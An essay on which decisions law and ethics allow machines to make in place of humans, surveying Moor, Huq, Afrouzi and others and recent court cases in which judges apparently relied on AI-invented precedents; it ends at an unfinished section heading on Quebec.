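# Which decisions machines may make in place of humans: the legal and ethical limits of delegating judgement to AI

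## The question, and the principle that law is made by people for people

Computer systems now produce results that once came only from people, such as diagnoses, credit refusals, choices of military target, inventions and draft laws. Legal systems accept some of these results and refuse others. For example, *Autonomous Vehicles*, chapter 482A of the statutes of the US state of Nevada, lets a fully autonomous car travel the highway with nobody in it. It deems the car's automated driving system to perform the physical acts that traffic law requires of a human driver. Courts, however, require their judgments to be those of a human judge, no matter how well a program might have written them.

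Both cases concern delegating judgement, which means letting a machine settle a question that a person used to settle, so that its output takes effect without a person deciding the question afresh. Debates on the subject often confuse three questions. The first is whether a machine can produce the result, which is a matter of engineering and measurement. The second is whether the law recognises the result, so that a machine's refusal or ruling has legal effect. Statutes and case law answer that, and the answer changes when they change. A legislature may give legal force to a score that is little better than a guess, or withhold it from a flawless judgment written by a program. The third question is whether a machine ought to produce the result, which neither test scores nor statutes can settle.

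### The first clear statements of the question

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the question of what computers ought to do after creating ELIZA, an early chatbot, in 1966. It troubled him that users believed the program was intelligent. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may be correct. He argued that people should still not give computers such tasks, because a computer would always reach its answer "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded, as quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), that because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, nobody should now give them tasks that demand wisdom. His argument rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary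 of the book, describes deciding as computation, which a programmer can write down, and choosing as the product of judgment, which draws on emotion and other things outside mathematics.

Three years later Moor (1979), a philosopher at Dartmouth College, replied in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* He began with the objection that computers do not decide anything, since people merely use them to decide. He thought this confused the power to make a decision with the ability to make it. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only the president has the power to, because voters conferred it. People can confer power on a computer in the same way. As for ability, he pointed to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, adjusted the formula as it played more games, and eventually beat a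 human champion. On his account, a computer that surveys the options, weighs them and selects one has made a decision.

Weizenbaum had called computers outsiders to human affairs. Moor objected that an outsider may lack information and still be competent. A visiting physician, for example, may treat a community's illnesses better than any of its members could. Moor therefore treated a computer's competence at a given kind of decision as an empirical question, and described two kinds of evidence for it. The record of right and wrong answers is enough when the standards are clear, as in betting on horses. When they are fuzzy, as in grading essays, nobody can score that record reliably, so an assessor has to examine the justification for each decision. He put judging and psychiatry in the fuzzy group, and saw no reason in principle why a computer could not one day give excellent justifications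 for decisions in those fields.

He considered three rules that might limit even competent computers: they should never make decisions that people want to make, that people make more competently, or that people cannot override. He rejected all three because he could describe circumstances in which breaking each rule had far better consequences. He kept only one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or how to rank them.

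Weizenbaum would therefore bar machines from whole kinds of task, however well they perform them, while Moor would bar them only from choosing ends and would judge every task on the evidence. Moor's limit is hard to maintain. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that values are so intertwined with computer decision-making that nobody can keep computers from choosing them. For example, a program that approves loans has to balance the bank's losses from bad borrowers against the harm of refusing good ones, and any setting of that balance ranks one interest above another. If a manager chose the setting, Moor's rule is met. If the program derived it from past data and nobody reviewed it, a machine has in effect ranked the values within an ordinary task that Moor's test would have allowed.

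### Law by people and law for people

The Roman jurist Hermogenian wrote around AD 300 that all law is established for the sake of human beings, a principle that bears on which decisions machines may make in their place. Justinian's Digest preserves the sentence (Digest 1.5.2). Hermogenian was only explaining why he would discuss persons before other matters. The next fragment of the Digest divides all persons into free people and slaves, so the maxim was compatible with slavery and should not be mistaken for a theory of equal rights.

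The modern wording comes from Eidenmüller's *The Rise of Robots and the Law of Humans*, a 2017 article based on his inaugural lecture as professor of commercial law at Oxford. He writes that law has always been "made by humans and for humans". The phrase combines a claim about authorship, that people make and apply the law, with a claim about benefit, that law exists to serve people's interests. Hermogenian's sentence states only the claim about benefit. In *Todo derecho ha sido creado por causa de los hombres*, an essay on the maxim, García also links it to authorship, arguing that law is a creation of the human mind and takes effect only through human conduct.

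For most of history, nobody needed to separate law by people from law for people, because only people could make legal decisions. Now the two can conflict. Suppose a tribunal of officials takes a year to decide each disability benefit appeal and gets one in ten wrong, while a program would decide the same afternoon and get one in fifty wrong. Law by people would mean keeping the officials, but the program seems to serve people better, unless being heard by another person is itself one of the interests that law should serve.

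Driving raises the same conflict on a larger scale. In 1979 Moor asked his readers to imagine that computers drove far more safely than people, and that accidents soared whenever a passenger took back control. He argued that there would then be a persuasive moral argument for denying people the override. Eidenmüller cites figures of about 1.3 million road deaths a year worldwide, with human fault behind roughly 90% of fatal accidents. Yet in a later post, Oxford Law Blogs' *How Shall We Regulate Autonomous Machines?* (2019), he sees nothing wrong with letting people drive even if their skill falls well short of a machine's, or with demanding that autonomous cars be much safer than human drivers before they join ordinary traffic. He would even consider relaxing the standard of care for people, because identical standards would make machines cheaper to run and could push people out of one activity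 after another.

This position is coherent, but it leads to more deaths, including those of pedestrians and passengers who had no say in who was driving. Someone who reads the principle mainly as a claim about benefit will find that hard to accept. The principle doesn't settle the disagreement, because one side can rely on "by people" and the other on "for people".

### Why rules about machines are rules for people

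Gervais (2021), in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, bases a different argument for keeping people in view on what law can do. He observes that a legal system can imprison a person but cannot make a crow fly west instead of east. Legal rules work by setting out what people must or must not do, and because the mind governs human behaviour, the real target of a legal rule is a human mind. In his view, this also holds for companies, since human minds decide what a company does, and for the rivers and lakes to which some legislatures have given rights, since people have to exercise those rights for them.

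The usual legal remedies do not work on a machine. A fine costs it nothing, and prison does not deter it. A court could issue an injunction ordering the machine to stop, but Gervais points out that the order would have no effect unless someone willing and able to obey it turned it into code. Switching the machine off is the nearest thing to a punishment. Gervais would make an off switch compulsory, but he concedes that it may fail, that copies of the program may be running elsewhere, and that it does not remedy harm already done. He concludes that every rule about machines is in practice a rule for the people who build, sell and use them.

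Nevada's statute fits this account well. It deems the system to be driving, but places the financial and reporting duties on people and companies. Anyone who wants to test an autonomous vehicle on a highway must first show $5 million of insurance or put up the same sum, and whoever is responsible for the test must report any crash that injures someone or causes more than $750 of damage.

The argument shows that law needs a person to hold to account, but not that a person must take each decision. Gervais writes that a rule requiring a human decision, or human review of a harmful one, does not imply that the human will decide better, only that the law will have an identifiable target. Making the manufacturer liable for whatever its product does would also provide a target, without requiring a human decision in each case. It is harder to assign responsibility when a machine reaches a harmful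 decision in a way that no programmer, owner or user could have foreseen, because blaming any of them would be unfair. Writers on the subject call this a responsibility gap. For such cases Gervais proposes compulsory insurance, which would compensate the victim but still leave nobody to blame.

### Whether a robot should have legal personality

One way to close the gap would be to hold the machine itself responsible. That would require legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which humans and companies have and AI systems do not. Eidenmüller thinks whether a society should grant it to machines depends on that society's "deep normative structure", meaning its shared value judgements. In his view, a utilitarian society, which judges rules by the welfare they produce, would have reason to grant it.

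He builds the case from self-driving cars. A car that learns from experience will behave in ways its maker could not fully foresee, so a court might one day have to excuse the maker and hold the car liable. A car that can owe damages would presumably also need to own property and make contracts. Smart cars already act purposefully, much as people would in the same situation. People tend to treat human-like robots as if they were human, so protecting robots from abuse might improve how people treat each other. Companies already have legal personality, and a robot seems no less real than a company. Legal personality would also allow new sanctions, such as cancelling the car's legal capacity, detaining it or destroying it. In a loose precedent from 2015, police in St. Gallen, Switzerland, seized a robot that had bought ecstasy and a fake Hungarian passport online as part of an art installation.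 They released it after three months.

Eidenmüller himself rejects the proposal on two grounds. First, he argues that only humans understand what rights and obligations mean, whereas a robot manipulates symbols without grasping their meaning, so it can conform to a rule but never follow one. Second, he argues that laws express what a society believes it means to be human, and that giving machines the same standing would dehumanise the world. He answers the comparison with companies by noting that a company always acts through humans, who take its final decisions "at least for the time being".

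These arguments are not equally strong. The claim about understanding is a prediction that machines will never acquire a certain ability, and future machines could prove it wrong. The reply about companies weakens as boards leave more of their decisions to software. The claim about the human condition is stronger because no advance in engineering could refute it, but it will persuade only those who already accept that one purpose of law is to express our humanity.

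The same article raises a more practical objection to making autonomous cars legal persons. Eidenmüller recommends holding manufacturers strictly liable for accidents the cars cause, without proof of fault, and backing this with compulsory insurance, because the manufacturer knows the technology and is best placed to control its risks. If that works, even a utilitarian gains little from making the car a legal person. Detaining a car also punishes its owner, if Gervais is right about whom law can reach.

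### One loan application, handled in three ways

Much of the disagreement about machine decisions arises because people use one phrase for quite different arrangements. Suppose a baker asks for a €15,000 loan to buy a delivery van.

In decision support, a machine gives a score, draft or recommendation, and a person makes the decision. For example, a program at one bank reads a business owner's accounts and produces a poor score. A loan officer asks her why her takings fell last winter, learns that roadworks had closed the street, and approves the loan. MYCIN, a medical program that Moor describes, worked this way. It applied more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections, and it could explain how it had reached a conclusion, so the physician could check it. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

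At another bank, the program itself refuses the loan, and the refusal stands unless somebody intervenes. The bank has delegated the judgement but kept human oversight, which means that staff can check any decision, correct it or suspend the program. The corresponding standard for weapons is meaningful human control. Its details are disputed, but the core idea is that people must keep enough knowledge of a weapon, and enough power over it, to be answerable for each use of force.

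The baker's third bank refuses her overnight and sends a letter. No employee has seen the file or could have changed the result. This is a solely automated decision, which means that no person has a real influence on the outcome.

The staff's actual practice matters more here than the bank's procedures. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias, and Gervais cites research finding that they usually follow a machine's suggestions. If an officer has four minutes per file and signs whatever the score implies, the decision is close to solely automated, even if the score was meant only to support the officer's judgement.

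How much there was to decide also matters. If a fixed rule had barred any loan above three months' takings, the officer and the program would have done the same sum and reached the same answer. The officer would not have been free to make allowance for the roadworks. Lawyers call the freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes discretion, and people usually argue hardest for a human decision-maker where discretion is wide.

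The baker will want to know why the bank refused her and what she can do about it. Reason-giving means stating the grounds on which the bank in fact decided, so that she can understand and answer them. Contestability is her practical ability to challenge the refusal and have it changed. A letter that reports only an insufficient score gives her neither. Nor can the bank defend its program by its results alone, because it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Its record of right and wrong decisions is therefore incomplete, and anyone checking a refusal must rely mostly on the reasons given.

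## The proposed right to a human decision

A right to a human decision would let people insist that a person rather than a machine decide important matters about them, such as an application for benefits. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains a version of it. Whether people have a claim to a human decision where no statute grants one depends on the grounds for that claim.

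In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq tested the main grounds for such a right and found that none of them supports a general one. He concentrated on governments' use of machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to classify new ones. People choose the program's goal, select its data and adjust it until it works, so if any human involvement were enough, every machine decision would already satisfy the right. Huq therefore takes the right to require a person's involvement after the program has classified the individual, which in practice would mostly mean a right to have somebody review the decision.

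### The grounds that Huq rejects

The simplest argument for the right is that people decide more accurately than programs. Huq replies that programs will often make fewer errors overall on tasks that both can do. He adds that American constitutional law guarantees only a process that keeps errors at an acceptable level, not a correct result. So this argument supports a human decision only where people are more accurate.

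Another argument for the right is that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves, even when this doesn't change the outcome. Huq doubts that the law protects this interest for its own sake, since most criminal defendants take part through a lawyer. He also does not accept that a human decision always shows more respect. An official who ranks benefit claimants in a few minutes, airs their failings and perhaps dislikes them can humiliate them in ways that a program does not. He suspects that the remaining wish for a human listener is close to an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share. The comparison with a rushed official is fair, but it could equally support giving claimants a better hearing.

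People may also want to take part because they have information that the machine lacks. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq thinks her case is a misleading argument for human review, because reviewers would also hear from people whom the program had rightly refused, and some of them would win. Wealth and education might be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Where the law makes only a fixed list of facts relevant, a reviewer can seldom add anything.

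He also cites evidence that human review can make a system worse. Studies found that when probation officers overrode a statistical risk assessment, accuracy fell. Until 2005, US federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq concedes that disparity alone does not prove error, so the probation studies are the better evidence for his point.

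Huq's answer to Taylor herself is less convincing. He says that a mistake does not in itself wrong her, because even criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people, and that the right question is whether the system was flawed. But people convicted by a criminal court can appeal, and Taylor needed a way to challenge the false record. Huq's evidence counts against relying on human reviewers to raise overall accuracy, but not against giving her a way to correct that record. A well-designed program might do that as well as an official.

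Huq also addresses the objection that a machine acts without reasons. He replies that governments often do the same, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that the reasons for a machine's decision already exist in its designers' choices of goal and data. Those choices explain why the program works as it does, but they don't give a claimant reasons for a refusal, because they don't tell her which facts about her led to it.

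Others object that a program judges people by the groups they resemble. Huq explains what is right in this objection with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of those odds. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees the blue screen, and she would have believed something else if it had been green. Evidence like the friend's matters when a court establishes what somebody did, because punishment based only on odds does not depend on conduct and so cannot deter. It matters less for prediction, which is what governments mostly use these programs for.

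Huq adds that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's. This seems to overlook that an innocent person fined because she was statistically likely to be guilty can complain that nothing she did could have changed the result. But her complaint is about the evidence, not whether a human or a program decides, since a program could consider evidence about her in particular and a human official could rely on a stereotype.

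The last group of grounds for the right concerns society as a whole. Human involvement makes state power slower and more expensive to use. It may guard against automation bias, and it leaves room for the law to develop, because a human judge, unlike a program, doesn't need a fully specified goal. Huq takes these concerns seriously but doubts that an individual right is the way to address them, because scattered individuals, each deciding whether to object, are unlikely to restrain a powerful agency. He thinks regular audits would guard better against complacency, and that breaking up concentrated power would address imbalances of power more directly.

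### A right to a good machine, or to a better decision

Huq would still keep machines away from questions where there is too little past data or nothing measurable to predict, and from decisions that are partly ethical or otherwise normative. The last exception is very large, since he accepts that many questions in civil and criminal trials are partly normative. His case against the right is therefore strongest for large numbers of similar predictions and applies much less to trials.

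Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" for decisions that machines can suitably make. At a minimum, the program should not rely on flawed training data and should meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves the details for later work. A claimant can learn almost nothing from a single refusal about whether the program is well calibrated, so she could use this right only if someone with access to the data and the results of many cases had already checked the program's calibration.

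In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, draws from Huq's article the broader principle that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He points out that human judgment also has measurable faults, so the choice always depends on which does better. If a machine does, a right to a human decision would entitle people to the worse decision. Some claimants wait years for an official's decision, and he thinks many of them might prefer an automated system. eBay buyers and sellers can settle disputes with a fully automated tool, and those who have used it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute.

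The principle is hard to reject, because nobody wants a worse decision, but it doesn't define "better". Machines will increasingly make better decisions than people if the criteria are accuracy, speed and cost, but they may not if the criteria also include being heard by someone who can answer for the result. The arguments for a human decision are largely about which criteria should count.

### Objections that depend on what machines can do

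Some arguments for a right to a human decision rest on tasks that machines do badly. Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, derives a right to a human judge from the right to a fair trial, which obliges a court to properly consider each side's evidence and arguments. He concedes that an AI judge could be at least as independent and impartial as a human one, but argues that AI cannot weigh complicated evidence as a whole or follow changes in what a society thinks is fair. For example, the European Court of Human Rights expects national courts to ask whether harsh public criticism went beyond generally accepted limits of exaggeration, and Górski doubts that an AI judge could determine this.

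Górski's premises are that a fair trial requires proper consideration and that AI "in its current state of development" cannot give it. The second premise describes the technology of 2023, and it would be false of a program that handled evidence and changing attitudes as well as good judges do. Górski admits that many humans cannot assess evidence properly either.

A deeper argument rests on moral perception. Janna van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, uses the term for seeing others as people with inner lives that matter, and responding to them accordingly. She builds on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, for whom seeing another person justly is a task that never ends, and on the legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar, who thinks that judges need this ability to do justice to the particulars of a case. On this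 argument, a program cannot judge a person well because it works with fixed, quantified descriptions, and judging well requires seeing the person as an individual who can never be fully described.

The best reply comes from van Grunsven's own account of how often people fail at this. She describes a long history of others seeing autistic people as empty or merely ill, and similar failures towards disabled, Black, ageing and transgender people. A defendant from one of these groups has little reason to assume that a human judge will see her justly. Technology can also help, as when devices that let non-speaking autistic people express themselves have led others to recognise the minds they had overlooked.

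If moral perception matters because it leads to fairer treatment, researchers can compare how fairly judges and programs treat people, and a good enough program would do better. But van Grunsven also argues that one of law's aims is to help people see each other better. A perfect program would not obviously serve that aim, because it could treat every defendant fairly without any human having to look at one. This gives society a reason to have humans do some of the judging, but it less clearly gives any individual defendant a right to a human decision.

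### Deciding for the right reasons

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi assumes that machines have every ability better engineering could give them. He argues that an AI judge should still not decide cases, even if its opinions matched, word for word, what a good human judge would have written.

He compares it with two imaginary judges. One is a Martian, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who knows the position of every particle and can predict by physics alone what ink will appear on a human judge's page. The other is a "syntax monster", which predicts the same page from statistical patterns in other texts. Suppose each of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only describe particles, and the monster can only describe patterns of letters. Neither answer even attempts to justify the order.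 The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A legal decision should rest at least partly on a normative reason, meaning something that bears on what ought to be done, such as a rule or a precedent.
2. AI systems reach their decisions only through correlations in data.
3. A correlation is not a normative reason.
4. AI systems should therefore not decide legal cases, even if they always reach the right result.

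Afrouzi accepts some uses of AI. Economists' market forecasts already rest on correlations, so in Afrouzi's view AI could make them instead and nothing would be lost.

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued in 2019 that once AI can write persuasive opinions, there will be little reason to prefer human judges for most legal questions. Afrouzi replies that the AI's decision would not be based on the opinion accompanying it. This matters most in hard cases, where several results may be defensible. He argues that in these cases a result is right partly because a proper process produced it, and that a process based on correlations cannot make a result right in this way.

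The strongest objection to Afrouzi is that human judges' stated reasons may not be their real ones. A judge may rule against a defendant because she dislikes him, perhaps without realising it, and then write a respectable opinion. Afrouzi answers that if this were generally true, it would discredit human judges without justifying artificial ones. He also rejects the comparison between a brain's chemistry and a program's statistics. He likens brain chemistry to the current in a computer's circuits, and the statistics to conscious reasoning, which in people can involve real reasons. He finds juries harder to explain, because they deliberate in secret, give no reasons and may agree on a verdict for different reasons. He suggests several answers but is not sure that any of them works, and accepts that he may need to limit his argument to trials without a jury.

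His first answer does not fully meet the objection. The objection requires only that nobody can check whether human judges act on reasons, so that courts of appeal must in practice review the written opinion, as Volokh would have them do with a machine. Afrouzi also sets his standard so low that, as he notes, even a decision made on a tyrant's whim would meet it. Because the standard would accept that decision but reject one made by a careful, consistent machine, it is a weak guide to whom people should want as a judge.

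The second step is also open to doubt. Afrouzi holds that an AI system only ever predicts what people would do or approve of. That fits a program trained to flag the posts a human moderator would flag, but it is a less natural description of a system that works through a rule step by step and reaches a different result when the rule changes. Afrouzi would say that such a system still relies on correlation, but he does not disqualify human reasoning because of its underlying chemistry, so he needs to explain better why the two cases differ. His argument does not depend on how accurate AI systems are, but it would fail if a machine really acted on reasons, a possibility he sets aside as science fiction.

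Some legal scholars make the wider claim that AI's shortcomings as a judge are structural and that no amount of improvement will remove them. They argue that questioning witnesses, applying the law to the testimony and justifying the result each require an understanding that computation cannot supply. This argument does not separate shortcomings that would show in the results from those that would not. The first kind, such as misreading a frightened witness, can be tested for, and human judges are themselves poor at reading witnesses' emotions. Calling such a shortcoming permanent is a forecast, and forecasts about what AI cannot do have often been wrong.

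A program could also lack understanding in a way that never showed in its results. If it did everything a good judge does and critics still objected that it lacked understanding, they would be relying on a view of what judging is. No engineer could refute that view, but a legislature could adopt a different one. The claim that a machine cannot be a judge is therefore best read as conditional. It holds for a machine without understanding as long as "judge" means someone who understands what is at stake for another person, and people would still have to decide whether to keep that meaning.

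### Who is entitled to judge

The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that, among equals, a person may judge others only if the roles could be reversed. Because a machine can never stand trial or lose its home, they conclude that it should not judge people, however accurate it is.

One reply is that the roles are often not reversible between humans either. A judge who is a citizen will never face deportation, yet she may order it for others. Afrouzi similarly cites colonial judges against the related view that only members of a community are able to judge it, since these outsiders did decide cases. But colonial judges also stood above the people they ruled on, so the example illustrates the worry about such judges more than it removes it. Moor's competent outsider, the visiting physician, does not help either, because patients can decline a physician's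 treatment but people cannot decline a court's orders.

The philosopher John Tasioulas appeals instead to answerability. On this view, anyone who uses public power against a person owes that person an answer, which means both explaining the decision and taking responsibility for it. Only a fellow human being can give such an answer, because a machine can produce an explanation but cannot take responsibility, so the state should not leave these decisions to machines.

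One reply is that the officials who chose the machine can answer for it, much as Gervais would hold manufacturers and users to account. But they can answer only for adopting the system, since none of them decided that this woman was lying about her income. If none could have foreseen the finding, there may be a responsibility gap. A better reply is that human judges are not very answerable either. Many legal systems protect them from being sued over their rulings, and jurors do not have to explain their verdicts. Still, a judge puts her name to a decision she could have made differently.

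Making machines more accurate would not defeat either argument. Both would fail if machines could bear responsibility and suffer the consequences of judgment, but then the law would also have to reconsider whether machines should have legal personality. Both arguments are stronger for some decisions than for others. It matters a great deal that a person answers for a criminal conviction, which condemns someone, but much less that a person answers for a pension calculated from a fixed table, where there is little to answer for. The arguments therefore support, at most, a right to a human decision where the state blames or coerces people, or has wide discretion over them.

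### What people want to delegate

A simpler ground would be that people want humans to decide. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about delegating tasks to AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life and work. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, which produced 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

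The answers depended heavily on the task. Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest average scores, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest (1.51). Medicine and physical health scored 1.95. Across all areas, respondents chose "none" in 16% of ratings and "the entire amount" in 15%. For mental health, they chose "none" in 32% of ratings. Respondents trusted AI agents less (3.02 on a five-point scale) than human workers (3.41) or teams of humans and AI (3.43).

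Respondents wanted to delegate more if they trusted the AI more, expected to save money or had already used AI for the same task. They wanted to delegate less if they feared that their lives would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers allowed for the other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person makes the final decision. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. The written answers only partly support this conclusion. About two-thirds asked for help or collaboration and nearly half asked the AI to do the task itself, but only 9% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. The researchers put this question only to people who wanted at least some AI involvement, so the answers exclude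 those most opposed to delegation.

The study's scenarios were hypothetical, and none of its nine areas covered courts or public officials. All the respondents had experience of AI, and 62% viewed it positively. More importantly, they were delegating their own tasks. A traveller who lets an agent book her flight can cancel the booking or stop using the agent. When a bank's program refuses the baker a loan, she has to accept the result of a program the bank chose. Someone could be willing to let an agent plan her travel and still object to a machine deciding whether she may keep her children.

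Even a survey about courts would be a weak basis for a right to a human decision. Huq describes how, in 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program for finding dangerous water pipes. Under pressure from residents, it went back to human judgment, which found far fewer. The residents' wishes gave the city a reason to explain the program better, and perhaps to let them vote on it, but did not give each household a right to demand that humans choose the pipes when this would leave more of its neighbours with dangerous ones.

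In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese predicts that calls for human decisions may fade, and that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions in some fields. The link between past use and willingness to delegate fits that prediction, although it may only mean that people who like automation try it first. If most people did come to prefer machine judges, a right based on preference would disappear. But a defendant's argument that the state owes her an answerable human being would be no stronger or weaker than before.

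## Judges and arbitrators who hand their rulings to AI

The question of whether people are entitled to a human judge came before three judges in *FJL v TGO* (2026), a High Court of South Africa case about school fees. The case concerns a divorced couple with a 13-year-old son and a younger daughter. Their 2019 settlement required the father to pay for private schooling. He stopped paying in March 2025, and in October the school ended the children's enrolment contract. In November he asked the High Court for an urgent order moving them to a public school.

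An acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily as a judge, refused and ordered that the children stay where they were. The father then applied for permission to appeal, which suspended the order. In March 2026 the acting judge refused permission and, at the mother's request, put the order back into force while the father turned to a higher court. He appealed against this second ruling, and three High Court judges heard the appeal in May.

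### The errors in the acting judge's ruling

Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers gave the court a list of mistakes in the ruling's references. Both sides agreed on 11, although the table in the judgment has 12 entries. A law librarian and a court researcher confirmed the mistakes. Citations for some real cases led to unrelated ones, and some quotations included passages from other judgments that the acting judge had not named. One case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", did not exist, yet the ruling cited it in five paragraphs. The acting judge also credited some references to the mother's junior counsel, who had never supplied them.

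Most of these mistakes are weak evidence of AI use. Two of the entries confuse two judgments that are both called *Knoop v Gupta* and appear in the same volume of law reports, a mistake a tired lawyer could make without any software. The invented case is harder to explain that way. Justice Ingrid Opperman thought the most plausible explanation was AI, since language models sometimes make up references, which is known as hallucination. But she made no finding that the acting judge had used AI. She considered it improper to ask him in private, and he had not yet had a chance to answer in a proper forum.

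All three judges dismissed the father's appeal. Justice Wright, joined by Justice Mahosi, thought the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. Only Opperman, who wrote separately, discussed it, and the result did not depend on those remarks. *The right to a human judge*, an analysis by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, points out that such remarks may persuade later courts but do not bind them.

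### Opperman's argument from the Constitution

Section 34 of South Africa's Constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided "in a fair public hearing before a court" or, where appropriate, another independent tribunal. Opperman argued that invented cases are not law, because other people must be able to find the law and check it. A judge who relies on such cases does not give the parties the decision according to law that section 34 promises. She also argued that a judgment must reflect the judge's own considered view. Having to give reasons makes judges accountable to the parties and the public and discourages arbitrary decisions. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the acting judge had infringed the father's rights and broken his oath of office.

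Her argument about invented law applies equally to a judge who makes up a precedent unaided, but not to a program that accurately cites only real cases. Her argument about the judge's own view goes further, because it applies even to a flawless ruling if no judge has thought it through. Only this second argument is a reason to reserve judging for people. It has limited support in the wording of section 34, which guarantees a court but does not specify who must sit on it.

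Webber Wentzel finds better support elsewhere in the Constitution, which allows the appointment of any "appropriately qualified woman or man" as a judicial officer and requires that person to take an oath. The Constitutional Court has also held that a fair hearing includes proper consideration of the case. The firm concludes that South Africans have a right to a human judge. This is a sound reading of the current text, but it depends on the rules for who may hold judicial office, which an amendment could change.

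For the father, Opperman only reconsidered the enforcement order herself, using real authorities, and she reached the same result as the acting judge. She found that the father had brought about the crisis by stopping the fees while living in luxury, and that a change of school would cause the children irreparable harm. She then said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers, for an investigation. She chose the Council over the body that handles complaints about judges because its authority over a lawyer continues after an acting appointment ends.

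### Whether a ruling survives invented precedents

Four weeks earlier, the Supreme Court of India had dealt with invented precedents more severely in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A tribunal had opened insolvency proceedings against a company based on six precedents. Three did not exist, and the tribunal had attached invented passages to the citations of the other three. The bank stated that its lawyers had not cited any of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal then repeated them without noticing the errors.

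The Supreme Court held that such a ruling is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the invented material made no difference to the result. It set aside both tribunals' rulings and sent the case back without considering who should win. The judges said they wanted courts to adopt AI, but with a human in control at every stage. They acknowledged that court orders could not settle the matter and that India's regulations on AI in adjudication were still under discussion. For now, this judgment contains the country's clearest national rule, which concerns fake precedents rather than machine decisions as such.

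The rule gives judges a strong reason to check their references, and nobody has to work out how much a fake case affected the ruling. But it can deprive an innocent party of a correct ruling. In *FJL v TGO* it would have cancelled the order that kept the children in their school, because of an error that neither they nor their mother had made. Opperman quoted the Indian judgment at length but did not adopt its remedy, and both sides accepted that the acting judge's order was not void. The higher court decided the question again, which gave the father the decision based on real law that the fake references had denied him. A higher court can do this only if it has the power, and enough evidence, to decide for itself.

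### Immunity from suit

Litigants have also tried suing the judge. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, which Eugene Volokh reported for Reason in August 2026, the plaintiff sued a Nevada state judge in federal court, alleging that the judge had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling. American judges have absolute immunity from civil liability for their judicial acts, even malicious ones. The plaintiff argued that a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegated all her decision-making acted without any jurisdiction.

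Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts consider the kind of act and the setting in which the judge performed it. Issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal judicial function, and for this purpose it did not matter how the judge had reached the ruling. The judge would have been immune even if the allegation were true, so Navarro did not need to find out whether it was.

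Judicial immunity protects judges from lawsuits by disappointed litigants, so that they can decide cases without fear. It covers even a judge who rules out of malice, so a decision that a judge is immune is not evidence that the ruling was valid.

Volokh notes that a litigant can still appeal to a state appellate court or ask it for a writ of mandamus, an order directing a lower court to do its duty. But an appeal court mainly examines the result and the stated reasons, so a litigant may lose the appeal, as the South African father did, without learning who or what made the original decision. A litigant can also raise the matter in disciplinary proceedings, which may punish the judge but do not change the ruling.

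All these remedies also require evidence, which is hard to get. Webber Wentzel explains that South African judges deliberate in confidence, that nothing obliges them to reveal how they drafted a judgment, and that courts presume they have kept their oath unless someone produces cogent evidence that they haven't. The errors in *FJL v TGO* were discovered only because the father's lawyers checked the citations. If a judge let a program decide a case and then corrected its references, there would be no such errors to find.

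A duty to disclose the use of AI would help, but Webber Wentzel found no binding instrument anywhere that imposes one on judges. Under guidance in England and Wales, judges generally need not describe their preparatory work, and under New Zealand's guidance they need not disclose using a chatbot. By contrast, Council of Europe guidelines from December 2025 give parties a right to know which parts of a ruling AI assisted with. According to press reports, a draft South African policy would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI and name the tool. A judge under such a duty could still hide the use of AI, but doing so would be a clear breach.

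### What Quebec's judges may use AI for

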